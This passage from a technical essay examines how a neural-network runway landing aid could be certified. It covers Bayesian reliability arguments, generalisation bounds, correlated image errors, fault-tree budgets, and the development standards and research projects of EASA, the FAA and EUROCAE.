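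None of this depends on how the software was produced. For handwritten code, regulators accept development work in place of a measured failure rate. That work gives less assurance when a component is trained, so it is tempting to rely more heavily on flight hours for learned components than for earlier software.

### What prior confidence adds

Strigini and several colleagues have since worked out the best reply to the 1993 argument, which they call conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor first assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities using the record. Hardly anyone can justify such a complete set of probabilities, and the answer depends heavily on it when the record contains no failures. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "90% sure that the rate is below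 this figure", then calculates the lowest final confidence that any set of probabilities consistent with that statement would give.

Write θ for the prior confidence that the rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε, and p for the ceiling that the component must meet. After n hours without failure, Zhao and colleagues' result comes to this, in its approximate form for small rates:

confidence that the rate is at most p = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

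The worst case puts all the remaining doubt at a rate just above the target, where a bad component is hardest to tell from a good one. In one example, the target is the average American driver's rate of fatal accidents. An assessor who is already 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than that needs 69 million miles without a fatal accident, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

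The same formula works for the ceiling for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion flight hours. In the table, the prior confidence is again in a rate a hundred times lower than the ceiling, or one failure in 100 billion hours.

| Prior confidence | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years for a fleet flying 500,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 billion | 10,400 |
| 50% | 3.0 billion | 5,900 |
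| 90% | 755 million | 1,500 |
| 95% | None | None |

A prior confidence of 90% reduces the required hours by three quarters but still leaves 1,500 years of flying. At 95%, the applicant needs no failure-free hours. Between those two rows, the flight record can raise confidence in principle, but no real record is long enough to raise it much. Ten years of failure-free flying by this fleet would raise a confidence of 90% to 90.04%.

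The method is useful for major failure conditions. Scaled to the ceiling for those conditions, the same 90% prior cuts the failure-free flight time required from 300,000 hours to about 75,000, which the fleet flies in two months. Decent prior evidence and a modest flight record can therefore support each other for functions at DAL C. For a catastrophic failure condition, practically all the confidence has to come from evidence gathered before the first flight.

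Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% prior might rest on simple safety devices without learned parts, which engineers can verify in the conventional way. They acknowledge that nobody can yet prove the design of the learned software correct. If the landing aid steers and such a device guards it, that prior would be confidence in the device. Equally strong confidence in the network would need support from its test results, its development or some kind of proof, and the flight hours add almost nothing to that confidence.

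### Confidence for the next six months

Failure-free flight hours are better evidence of the chance of completing a fixed period of future flying without an accident than of the failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from the probability that the software contains no dangerous fault. If that probability is 50% and a fleet has operated for a year without failure, the chance of a second failure-free year is above 80% even in the worst case. If it is 90%, the chance is above 95%. Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion would have put the chance of a second failure-free year at 50%. The further ahead the prediction extends, the less the record counts, and the chance falls towards the prior probability that the software has no dangerous fault.

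Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, think this may explain how aircraft certification has worked. An airliner type might make 100 million to a billion flights in its life, and flight testing might supply 1,000. Their rule of thumb, stated most clearly in a set of their slides, is that the past record should be at least a tenth as long as the period ahead. No test programme could meet that for the whole life of a type. But only a few aircraft fly in the first six months, so flight tests may be enough to cover that period. The record from those months then supports the next six, when more aircraft are flying, and so on.

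Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculated how fast a fleet could grow this way. For 95% confidence that the next flight hours will be failure-free, a prior of 50% is enough if those hours are a fifth of the hours already flown. The required prior rises to 82% for as many hours as already flown, 92% for five times as many, and about 95% for a hundred times as many, which is practically the same as the confidence sought. If the operator keeps adding aircraft at a steady rate, the fleet will fly the five-fold hours in only about one and a half times the calendar period already flown.

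This is a sensible way to introduce a new aircraft. Like the FAA's plan, it builds up gradually, but Bishop and colleagues add more vehicles that do the same job, whereas the FAA's plan goes on to change the job. A record of drawing cues can justify putting cues in more aircraft, but the mathematics gives no basis for treating it as a record of steering.

The prior is also hard to justify for a learned component, because a network that misreads one image in a thousand plainly has faults. An assessor would have to believe that no misreading can ever lead to a crash, which is a belief about the whole landing system. Bishop and colleagues don't expect much confidence that the software in self-driving cars on public roads is fault-free, so they substitute a low estimated accident rate. They trust this approximation only for an early period with test vehicles.

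A 95% standard is not very high here, because it allows up to a one-in-twenty chance of an accident in each stretch of flying. An aircraft type that just meets the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures has about that risk over its entire service life, if the whole fleet flies 60 million hours.

### What a new role does to old hours

So far we have assumed that past and future flight hours are interchangeable. That holds only if the software version and the conditions stay the same and someone notices every failure. Any of the three may stop being true when the landing aid goes from displaying a cue to steering the aircraft.

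The maker will very likely retrain the network before seeking approval for it to steer, if only because it has collected so many new images. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles an updated version would have to drive, using their car with 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old, all the miles carry over. With 99% certainty, the new version has to drive another 19 million miles. With 80% certainty, it has to drive 170 million, far more than the old version originally needed, because the old version had strong evidence of its own and the new one has only the claim that it is probably no worse. Past a certain point, extra clean miles from the old version even weaken the case for the new one, since they support the possibility that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one isn't.

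Keeping the weights fixed avoids this, but the conditions may still change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered an unaltered self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They assumed 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, because fewer summer scenarios involve bad weather or poor light. Even with that assumption, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios were worth only about 120 summer ones, and more winter driving would not have helped much because the benefit levels off. Unlike the car, a landing aid with a clear-weather record that must now work in fog is moving to harder conditions, so its maker could not justify assuming that they are no worse.

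When the network takes over the controls, the images it receives can change even at the same airport on an equally clear day. A pilot flying by eye keeps the aircraft close to the proper approach path even if the network's cue is wrong, so the camera records the runway from roughly the right position. When the network steers, a small error moves the aircraft, and the next image is taken from a slightly wrong position. The network may have processed few such images in service, so the first error can lead to a second. Flight hours with a pilot at the controls, however many, would not show how the two errors combine.

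Repeated flights may also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. A frozen network gives the same answer to the same image, so 1,000 landings on one sunny runway are closer to one test repeated than to the 1,000 separate tests that the 3/n rule assumes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable chance of failure may still be very likely to pass a long series of similar tests. The calculations in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) show that further successes never reduce confidence in software that might be free of faults. If that possibility is ruled out, further successes may eventually reduce confidence, because a very long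 unbroken run starts to look like one test repeated.

When some failures go unnoticed, the flight hours needed to support a given limit rise in inverse proportion to the share that pilots report. If pilots report one misplaced cue in ten, a record of n hours with no reports limits the rate of reported errors to 3/n, but the actual rate could be as high as 30/n. Showing that the system meets the major ceiling then takes 3 million hours instead of 300,000. The share that pilots report is hard to know because the record doesn't include the unreported cues.

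The details of a failure matter as well as the count. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record how often a car's safety monitor was wrong, but not whether each error was a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that trying to compensate with a pessimistic assumption about the missing detail can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

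For the landing aid, the maker could avoid much of this by recording every estimate the network makes, whether or not the pilot notices anything, and later comparing it with the aircraft's measured position and the surveyed position of the runway. The record would then almost certainly include failures. Engineers could use the number, size and direction of the errors, and the conditions in which they happened, to estimate how often the network would have steered the aircraft wrongly. That estimate would be more useful than a record with no failures, although it would still cover only the approaches that pilots had flown.

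## What test results on held-out data can show

The maker of the landing aid can measure its network's error rate long before the aid has a service record. Before training starts, engineers divide their labelled images into three sets. They train the network on the training set, compare candidate versions on the validation set, and use the test set only after they have chosen a final version. A network can score well on its training images by memorising them, so only images that played no part in its development give a fair measure of its error rate.

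The true error rate is the share of images the network would get wrong out of all those the aircraft will ever take. Nobody can calculate it exactly, and the rate measured on test images may be lower by chance. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit, at a stated confidence, on how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data used to measure it. The bound assumes both sets come from the same mix of conditions. Ten million test images from sunny Florida would support a very tight bound, but it would not apply to winter evenings in Norway.

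### How many images a bound needs

The simplest bound is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent test images, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% and solving for n gives n ≈ 1.84/ε². The maker therefore needs about 1.8 million independent images to estimate the error rate to within 0.001, and about 18 billion for 0.00001.

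*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports on a joint project between the FAA and Daedalean on a landing system that processes six images a second. It estimates that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and that labelling them would take 20 people about six weeks. At those rates, 1.8 million images would take 85 hours of flying and 11 weeks of labelling, which is feasible for a serious company. Eighteen billion images would take about 850,000 hours of flying and over 2,000 years of labelling by the same 20 people.

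Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible error rate, including 50%, where test results vary most by chance, so it requires far more images than necessary for a network that is rarely wrong. If the true error rate is near one in a thousand, estimating it to within 0.0001 takes about 380,000 images with the usual normal approximation and 184 million with Hoeffding's inequality. If a network made no errors on 300,000 images, the 3/n rule would put its error rate below 1 in 100,000, but few vision networks are that accurate.

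The lack of independence between frames is a bigger problem than the choice of formula. Balduzzi and colleagues found that frames from an approach had to be about three seconds apart before their network's errors were unrelated. At six frames a second, 18 consecutive frames therefore contain about as much information as one independent image, and collecting 1.8 million independent images would take about 1,500 flight hours, not 85. Even 1,500 hours is an underestimate, because frames three seconds apart still show the same runway in the same weather.

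### Bounds based on the network's complexity

Other bounds can be calculated without a test set, from the training data and the number of different networks that training could have produced. The more possible networks there are, the more likely it is that one of them fits the training images by luck, and the bound has to allow for this.

Suppose a large network has a million weights, each with 256 possible values. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every possible setting of the weights at once, with a million training images, limits the gap between the training error and the true error to 1.67. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this limit is uninformative. A test set avoids the problem because the engineers fix the network before they see the test results, so the inequality has to cover only one network. This advantage shrinks if they reuse the test set to choose between networks. A team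 that tests 100 finished networks and keeps the best needs 4.1 million test images to get the guarantee that 1.8 million would give for a single network.

Large networks often generalise well in practice, so researchers have looked for bounds that reflect this, for example by using the fact that many trained networks can be compressed. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one such result for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% for a network whose measured accuracy was 65%. They recommend basing the guarantee on large test sets and using complexity bounds to spot networks that are too complex for their data.

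Their worked example gives a very tight bound on the average error in each of six measures of the runway's position in the image. The bound is within about 0.03 of the network's own estimated standard deviation, with at most a 1-in-10-million chance of being wrong. They acknowledge that they calculated it by assuming a million test images they did not have, taking the error figures from the validation set, and leaving out one runway on which the network was consistently off, most likely for lack of training data. The calculation also assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Their plots fit the curve well in the middle but less well at the extremes, where the errors that could put an aircraft beside the runway lie.

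### From wrong images to failures per hour

Regulators set ceilings on failure rates per flight hour, so the maker has to convert its test results to an hourly rate. The ceiling depends on how the system is used. When a pilot is flying by eye in daylight, Balduzzi and colleagues grade unflagged wrong guidance as major. A minor grade seemed defensible for a simple cue, but they chose the stricter one because plausible guidance could draw the pilot off the path unnoticed. When the system lands the aircraft itself, they grade the same fault as catastrophic, which lowers the ceiling from 1 in 100,000 per flight hour to 1 in a billion.

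Suppose the landing aid's network badly misplaces the runway in one image in a thousand. It processes six images a second during the last minute of the approach, or 360 images per landing. If each flight lasts an hour and ends in one landing, the network will average 0.36 wrong images per flight hour. If every wrong image caused a crash, the crash rate would be 360 million times the ceiling for catastrophic failures.

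But a wrong estimate lasts only a sixth of a second, and smoothing software will mostly hide it. Suppose it takes two seconds of bad estimates, or 12 in a row, to steer the aircraft off course. If errors are independent, the chance of 12 in a row is 0.001^12, or 1 in 10^36. Such a run could start at roughly 360 points, so the risk is about 3.6 in 10^34 per flight. If errors are fully correlated, the network gets every estimate in an approach right or every one wrong, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 per approach. The first risk is 24 orders of magnitude below the ceiling for catastrophic failures and the second is a million times above it, yet both are consistent with the same test result.

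The truth will be somewhere in between. Let p be the error rate per image and r the chance that an error on one image is followed by an error on the next. The expected number of two-second runs of errors per approach is then about 360 × p × (1 − r) × r^11. In the table, p is fixed at one in a thousand and r varies.

| Chance that the next image is also wrong | Two-second runs of wrong images |
|---|---|
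| 0.1% (independent) | 3.6 in 10^34 approaches |
| 10% | 3 in a trillion |
| 17% | 1 in a billion |
| 50% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 90 |
| Whole approach right or wrong | 1 in 1,000 |

The landing aid meets the catastrophic ceiling only if r is below about 17%. The risk is higher with r at 90% than at full correlation, because full correlation confines the wrong images to a few approaches, whereas at 90% they form many separate runs that are still long enough to do harm. Halving p only halves the risk, and with r at 90% the network could get no more than one image in 11 billion wrong and still meet the ceiling. Scoring the test set image by image gives p but not r.

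Consecutive images a sixth of a second apart look almost the same, so a low r would be surprising. If correlation fades at a steady rate, the three seconds that Balduzzi and colleagues measured correspond to an r of about 90%. This estimate is rough because they measured errors of all sizes, mostly small ones, on approaches from the training set. They also point out that some errors may be quirks that disappear when the image changes slightly. Nobody seems to have measured r for the rare large errors that matter here, which would require many examples of them.

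Even so, parts of their safety analysis assume independence, for simplicity. In one calculation, the network fails to detect the runway in one frame in ten, and the system drops its track after ten consecutive misses. Assuming independence, they put the chance of losing track within five minutes at 1.6 in 10 million. If r were 90%, the system would lose track about seven times in those five minutes. They say a complete assessment would have to include correlation.

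Balduzzi and colleagues' flight tests in Florida in March 2021 give some idea of the errors that occur in practice. On two approaches, the prototype locked onto something outside the runway, and on at least one of them it then gave wrong guidance. The team had distinguished false detections that line up by chance, which their formula covers, from real objects that the network mistakes for a runway. The false detections in flight were of the second kind, and a real object, such as a stretch of road, is still there in the next frame. A check for unfamiliar images, added later, easily caught the error on the first of the two approaches.

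### The emergency-braking case

The fullest published attempt to work from a safety target down to a neural network's error rate concerns a system that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) described the original design in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. It uses a camera and a neural network to detect the signs, and can warn the crew or apply the brakes. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, limited the design to the warning and reworked the numbers.

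The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the system must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. After allowing for reaction time and braking, the network has a little over a second to detect the sign and processes 12 images in that time. The pilot is also expected to look for signs, so a missing warning is a minor failure condition.

To divide up the permitted risk, Pai uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition down to the component failures that could cause it and combines their probabilities. The network's share is four failures in 10,000 flights, which becomes two in 10,000 per sign because an average flight passes two signs. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability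 m, the chance of failure is the binomial sum

P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) m^i (1 − m)^(12−i), for i from 7 to 12.

The sum equals the budget of two in 10,000 when m is about 0.124. For testing, Pai rounds this limit down to 0.1, where the sum is only a quarter of the budget. Pai then calculates the size of the test set from Hoeffding's inequality, using half the difference between the two limits as the tolerance and allowing a 1-in-1,000 chance of error.

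| What the requirement applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Missing warning | At most 1 in 1,000 per flight hour |
| Network's failure to confirm a sign | Fewer than 2 in 10,000 signs |
| Confirmation rule | At least 6 detections in 12 images |
| True miss rate per image | At most 12.4% |
| Measured miss rate per image | At most 10% |
| Test set | At least 26,393 independent images |

Pai also corrects earlier work by Dmitriev and colleagues, who classed a missed sign as a loss of the warning function, although the network can miss a sign while all the equipment is working. They also used a different probability formula, required 5 detections for confirmation, and permitted a miss rate of 19%. By the binomial formula, a network at that limit would miss about four signs in 10,000, twice the budget.

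A network can miss one image in ten and still meet a target of two missed signs in 10,000, but only because the calculation treats the 12 images as independent. Suppose a network detects nine signs out of ten in every image and always misses the tenth, perhaps because it is faded. Its miss rate per image is exactly 10%, which is acceptable, but it misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

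Pai accepts that the images are not independent, since they are consecutive frames of one video, but argues that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements. Engineers must then check the finished component on realistic, correlated data. This is a fair answer as long as the check counts missed signs as well as missed images. By the 3/n rule, it would take 15,000 separate sign encounters without a failure to show that the component meets its failure budget. That would require a lot of taxiing but is not unreasonable, and most of the evidence would then come from those encounters rather than from the 26,393 images.

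The paper acknowledges other limits. It leaves out false alarms and confusion with other signs, so its requirements are too optimistic. It assumes a working camera and undisturbed images, and does not yet deal with robustness. The miss rate may drift if airports change. Nobody has yet done a proper validation study of the method.

If missing a sign were catastrophic and the budget were one miss per billion signs, the same formula would lower the permitted miss rate per image from 12.4% to about 2%. The network would only have to be six times better to meet a target 200,000 times stricter. A company could probably build and test such a network within months, but it would need three billion encounters with actual signs to check the result.

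### What CoDANN and MLEAP found

EASA has supported research on these questions since July 2019, when it began the first of two Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) projects with Daedalean. According to *CoDANN II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the first project used a landing-guidance system to study how generalisation guarantees could fit into a safety assessment. It also proposed the development process that became the basis of learning assurance. The second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a system that detects other aircraft. Its researchers stressed that a guarantee measured on a developer's computer must still hold on the aircraft's hardware, and that it no longer holds if the images in service do not resemble those in the test.

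The FAA's project with Daedalean then tested these ideas on real flights, and its results show how hard it is to collect the right data. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the possible positions of the aircraft relative to the runway into 1,000 boxes, and had images for about 700 of them. Most of the empty boxes were positions that are dangerous to fly, such as steep approaches well off to one side. A pilot who only receives a cue from the network seldom flies there, but a network that steers the aircraft might take it there by mistake. Too few images showed bad weather, desert surroundings or runways over 50 metres wide. The test images must also occur in about the same proportions as in service, so filling every box wouldn't be enough. The number of boxes also grows quickly as parameters are added. Dividing ten parameters into ten intervals each gives ten billion boxes.

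Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years studying the same questions on a larger scale in EASA's MLEAP project. The project covered speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of damage to aircraft skins, and a neural-network version of a collision-avoidance system for drones. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues published the final report, *MLEAP*, in May 2024.

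Generalisation bounds gave precise results for networks of moderate size but inconclusive ones for deep networks. Some measures in the literature got worse as generalisation improved. It is also unclear what a headline figure such as 95% accuracy means when nobody has looked at how the errors in the remaining 5% of cases are distributed.

Galibert and colleagues had less encouraging results on data completeness. They identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, but none of the tools they tested could isolate any of them. The methods helped experts organise their judgment but did not replace it, and those tried on speech data gave no useful results. On robustness, which is how well a network copes with disturbed or unusual inputs, they found that engineers can mostly verify properties only near particular inputs. Sampling can test a wider range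 of inputs with less certainty, but no sample comes close to covering all possible images.

MLEAP therefore gave EASA a set of usable practices but did not resolve the methods that a critical vision system would need. Later work has focused on including imperfect networks in a system-level argument. EASA's 2024 guidance did not explain how to derive a network's performance requirements from a safety target. Pai set out to fill that gap, and parts of the work have gone to the joint EUROCAE and SAE committee. A newer FAA report by Paul, Prince and colleagues uses a runway-alignment system to show how safety assessments at several levels can find failure conditions specific to machine learning.

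### Whether an error rate belongs in a fault tree

The emergency-braking case involves a disagreement about method. Safety assessments conventionally assign failure probabilities to hardware and not to software, but Pai assigns one to the network.

The argument for treating a network's error rate as a failure probability is that a frozen network, like any program in service, fails whenever it receives an input it gets wrong. Adding up the probabilities of all those inputs gives its failure probability, which Pai proves is equal to the true error rate for a yes-or-no detector. The figure holds only while the mix of images stays stable, but hardware has a similar limitation, since a pump's failure rate depends on heat and load.

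Neogi (2024), in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, explains why one might resist comparing tests of a network to tests of a physical part. Physical behaviour is mostly continuous, so a few tests of a part support conclusions about the conditions between those tested. If a pump works at 100 bar and at 120, it will almost certainly work at 110. But a network that reads two similar images correctly may still misread a third halfway between them. Neogi, who works at NASA, considers testing necessary but insufficient, because it is unclear what it would mean for tests to cover a learned component's behaviour.

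Every aircraft in the fleet carries the same network, so treating its error rate as a random failure rate hides errors that occur together. Suppose the network always misreads one runway in low evening sun, and one in every 100,000 of the fleet's landings is made there in that light. The average error rate is then right at the limit for major failures, but the crews who make those landings get wrong guidance every time. Multiplying such rates, whether for successive images or for two copies of the same network, is even more misleading because it assumes the errors are independent.

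The conventional treatment errs in the opposite direction by leaving out the ordinary errors that remain in a network even after excellent development work. A network that misses one sign in ten and another that misses one in 10,000 would both add nothing to the fault tree, so the calculated result could be well below its ceiling while omitting the most likely cause of a missing warning. Neither treatment accounts for errors in conditions that nobody thought to include in the ODD or the test set.

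On balance, Pai is right to include the number, because leaving it out amounts to entering zero. It should be a rate per sign or per approach, which already includes any correlation between images, with a separate figure for each type of runway, weather and light. Engineers shouldn't multiply the rate by itself, and they should still do the work that the DAL requires.

For the landing aid, the maker would count the recorded approaches that contain a run of wrong images long enough to do harm. At one approach per flight hour, the number of varied approaches needed without such a run would equal the number of failure-free flight hours needed. That is practical for the major ceiling but not for the catastrophic one. A much smaller test could still show that the network is unfit to steer without other protection. If one approach in a test of 10,000 contained a harmful run, the maker could conclude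 with 95% confidence that the rate is above 5 in a million, which is 5,000 times the catastrophic ceiling.

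## What a controlled development process can show

A count of harmful approaches is useful only if the test images were new to the network, their labels were right, and the network on the aircraft is the one that engineers tested. A regulator can't check these conditions from the count, so it has to judge them from how the team worked, which development standards control. The standard for handwritten software also has a rule for moving a program from a low DAL to a high one.

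### How DO-178C grows with the DAL

DO-178C consists mainly of objectives, such as showing that the code complies with its detailed requirements. The team proposes how to meet each one. Some objectives call for independence, which means that someone other than the author does the checking. These are the usual counts:

| DAL | Objectives | With independence | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 2 | Tests of the finished program against its high-level requirements |
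| C | 62 | 5 | Detailed requirements, code reviews, tests that run every statement |
| B | 69 | 18 | Tests that take every decision both ways, checks that the design suits the computer |
| A | 71 | 30 | Tests of each condition within a decision, checks on code that the compiler adds |

Suppose a program sounds a warning when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At level C, a single test in which the warning sounds may be enough to run every statement. Level B needs a second test in which the warning does not sound. Level A needs three tests, to show that height and gear position can each change the outcome on their own.

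These tests are much less informative for a neural network. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can achieve 100% coverage. A team could meet the coverage target with one picture of a runway and learn almost nothing about how the network handles other pictures.

Another weakness of level D as a first step is that it hardly tests the effect of a network's missing traceability. Level D does not require the team to review the code or trace it to detailed requirements, so even a handwritten program is almost a black box, and a network is at little disadvantage. The missing traceability starts to matter at level C, where many of the 36 extra objectives concern detailed requirements, design and code.

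Under DO-178C, software being upgraded to a higher level gets no automatic credit for its earlier approval. The applicant determines the required level from the failure conditions of the new use, then compares the existing records with the objectives for that level. Records count where they meet the new level's standard of rigour and independence, and the applicant must fill the gaps. Moving from Level D to Level A adds 45 objectives and increases the number that need independent checks by 28.

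The team may fill gaps by working backwards from the finished code, writing detailed requirements, having someone review them, and running the missing tests. This is laborious, but the code contains most of the information needed. A network's weights, however, don't show who labelled the training images or whether anyone looked at the test results before choosing the final version. If the maker of the landing aid did not write these things down, nobody can recover them by studying the network.

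### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw development as a V. The left arm runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right arm runs back up through tests against each layer of requirements. EASA's learning assurance joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, engineers turn requirements into a trained network and check it on the team's own computers. In the second, they turn that network into a program for the aircraft's hardware and check it again.

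For the landing aid, the team starts by setting out what the whole system requires of its learned component, including the largest acceptable error in the runway's position, how the component should handle an image from outside its ODD, and what data it must record. The team then defines the ODD's parameters, which are more detailed than the whole system's operating conditions. For example, the system might be meant for paved runways in daylight, while the ODD gives ranges for the sun's height, the runway's width and the camera's angle.

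*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA does not prescribe a method for writing an ODD, and proposes a table-based one. It applies the method to pyCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large amounts of stored data. The resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task, which is helpful but doesn't show that its list of conditions is complete.

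The ODD guides data collection. The team sets requirements for the accuracy of labels, the traceability of each image to its source, and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. Independence is easy to lose with video. If the team shuffles all the frames before dividing them, many test images will have a near-copy in the training set, taken a sixth of a second earlier or later. Suppose the network is wrong on 1% of new images but only 0.1% of near-copies. If half the test set consists of near-copies, the measured error rate will be 0.55%, just over half the rate on new images. Dividing the data by runway avoids this, but a reviewer needs a record of the split to confirm that it was done.

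Before training, the team documents the type of network, the measure of error that training will reduce, the starting weights, and the software and hardware it will use. After training, it measures performance on the test set and checks the network against its requirements. It also examines how much the output changes when the image changes slightly or conditions are poor. An applicant has to show that the training software is dependable, or "qualify" it, only when claiming credit for it. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the preferred approach is to rely on that software as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen network.

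A full description of the trained network then serves as the specification for the second V. Engineers convert the network for the aircraft's computer, repeat the tests there, and check the whole component against the requirements from the first step. The W requires checks on what went into the network and what comes out of it, but never requires anyone to explain why these particular weights find runways.

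EASA recognises that some applicants will only partly meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability. They may then need an additional layer of protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup. Whether they need it depends on factors including the AI level, the criticality of the component and relevant service experience. Such protection can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

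### Evidence that a first project can skip

For each assurance level, EASA gives every objective one of three grades: the applicant should satisfy it with independence, should satisfy it, or may decide whether to satisfy it. EASA's table of objectives includes columns for DAL A and B, although EASA does not yet accept learned components at those levels.

At DAL D, the discretionary objectives appear to include quantified generalisation bounds, the final verification of the data and the ODD, and the check on estimated bias and variance. These appear to be compulsory from DAL C upwards. A company should confirm this reading with EASA before planning around it, and the final Issue 03 may change the grades. The table below shows what the landing aid's maker would face if it did only the compulsory work at DAL D and later wanted to move to a higher DAL.

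| Evidence | Apparent grade at DAL D | Apparent grade at DAL A | Could the maker produce it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on the test set | Compulsory | Compulsory | Already in the file |
| Robustness in adverse conditions | Compulsory | Compulsory | Already in the file, perhaps too thin |
| Generalisation bounds | Discretionary | Compulsory | Yes, with enough new test images |
| Final check of the data and ODD | Discretionary | Compulsory | Only if it kept the data and their history |
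| Bias and variance estimates | Discretionary | Compulsory | Probably only by training again |
| Reproducible training | Discretionary | Compulsory | Only with the original data, settings and software |

If the maker trained the same design ten times, each time on a different sample of runway images, bias would be the error that remained after averaging the ten networks' answers, and variance would be how much those answers differed. High variance means that the network on the aircraft depends heavily on which images happened to be in its training sample. The maker can't measure variance from one finished network, so it has to train others for comparison.

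By the earlier estimate, a Hoeffding bound to within 0.001 requires about 1,500 flight hours of images. A company has little commercial reason to pay for that to support a cue whose failure would have only minor effects, unless it already plans to use the network for something more critical. A low-criticality project can therefore succeed without producing the evidence that a more critical use requires.

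The maker should keep all its data and records, including the raw video, the labels and their history, every training configuration and a log of who used the test set. Storing these costs little compared with flying the approaches again, and it lets the maker postpone the most demanding calculations and still be able to do them later. The maker should also set aside some images that nobody uses during the first project, to serve as a fresh test set later.

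### The joint standard and the FAA's six measures

The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, follows the same W. Its central concept is the machine learning constituent. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, defines this as one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them. The committee treats the constituent as a single entity for assurance. For the landing aid, it would include the code that crops and resizes each camera image, since a change in the cropping could disrupt the network's output even if its weights stayed the same. A constituent can contain several items of software and hardware, or it can be one part of a larger item. Existing standards still apply to everything around it.

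The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before use. It leaves out information security and human factors, which separate groups are working on. Its objectives vary with the effect of a failure and go up to DAL C on aircraft. For ground systems, they go up to the grades that EASA lists beside DAL C, which differs from EASA's cap.

SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. The two statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its thresholds. A network that misplaces one runway in a thousand is then correct if its requirement allows two in a thousand, although the same error rate in a handwritten routine would be a bug. The safety of the network therefore depends on whether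 someone chose the right threshold.

The FAA wants more attention to the finished network, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and supply evidence. For the landing aid, they would be roughly as follows:

- precision, or how closely its estimates match the labelled runway positions
- behaviour, both inside the ODD and outside it
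- expected error on new images
- the statistical confidence in its estimates
- sensitivity, or how far an estimate moves when the image changes slightly
- completeness of the data across the range of valid images

The FAA has a point, because two teams could follow the same process and produce networks of very different quality. But nearly all of the FAA's measures come from data, and an inspector who receives only the network and a table of scores can't tell whether the test images were near-copies of the training images. I would therefore assess a learned component on both product and process, using EASA's records to support the FAA's measures.

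Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that the two agencies run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings where they can. This cooperation would be most useful for the measures above, since both approaches could use an agreed way to calculate expected error.

### From the training computer to the aircraft

Engineers train networks on powerful computers with general-purpose software, then convert them to run on much more limited aircraft hardware. The conversion can change a network's outputs. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a network performs many additions. Some hardware also stores each number with fewer digits.

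Repeating every test on the aircraft's computer would reveal any harm, but it is a lot of work. Reproducing the original answers to the last digit is harder still. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, instead propose working out how much the installed network's answers could differ from the original's before it broke one of its performance limits, then checking that the actual difference is smaller.

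One of Valot and colleagues' two test cases is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its designers allowed a maximum error of 1.0 on the network's output scale, and the largest error on the test set was 0.55. The installed version could therefore differ from the original by about 0.44 on any input and stay within the limit, because in the worst case the two errors add. They repeated this calculation for seven other performance measures and kept the strictest result, an allowance of 0.008.

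| Number format | Largest difference from the original | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers, simulated on a server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point, simulated on a server | 0.003 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers, simulated on a server | 0.02 | No |

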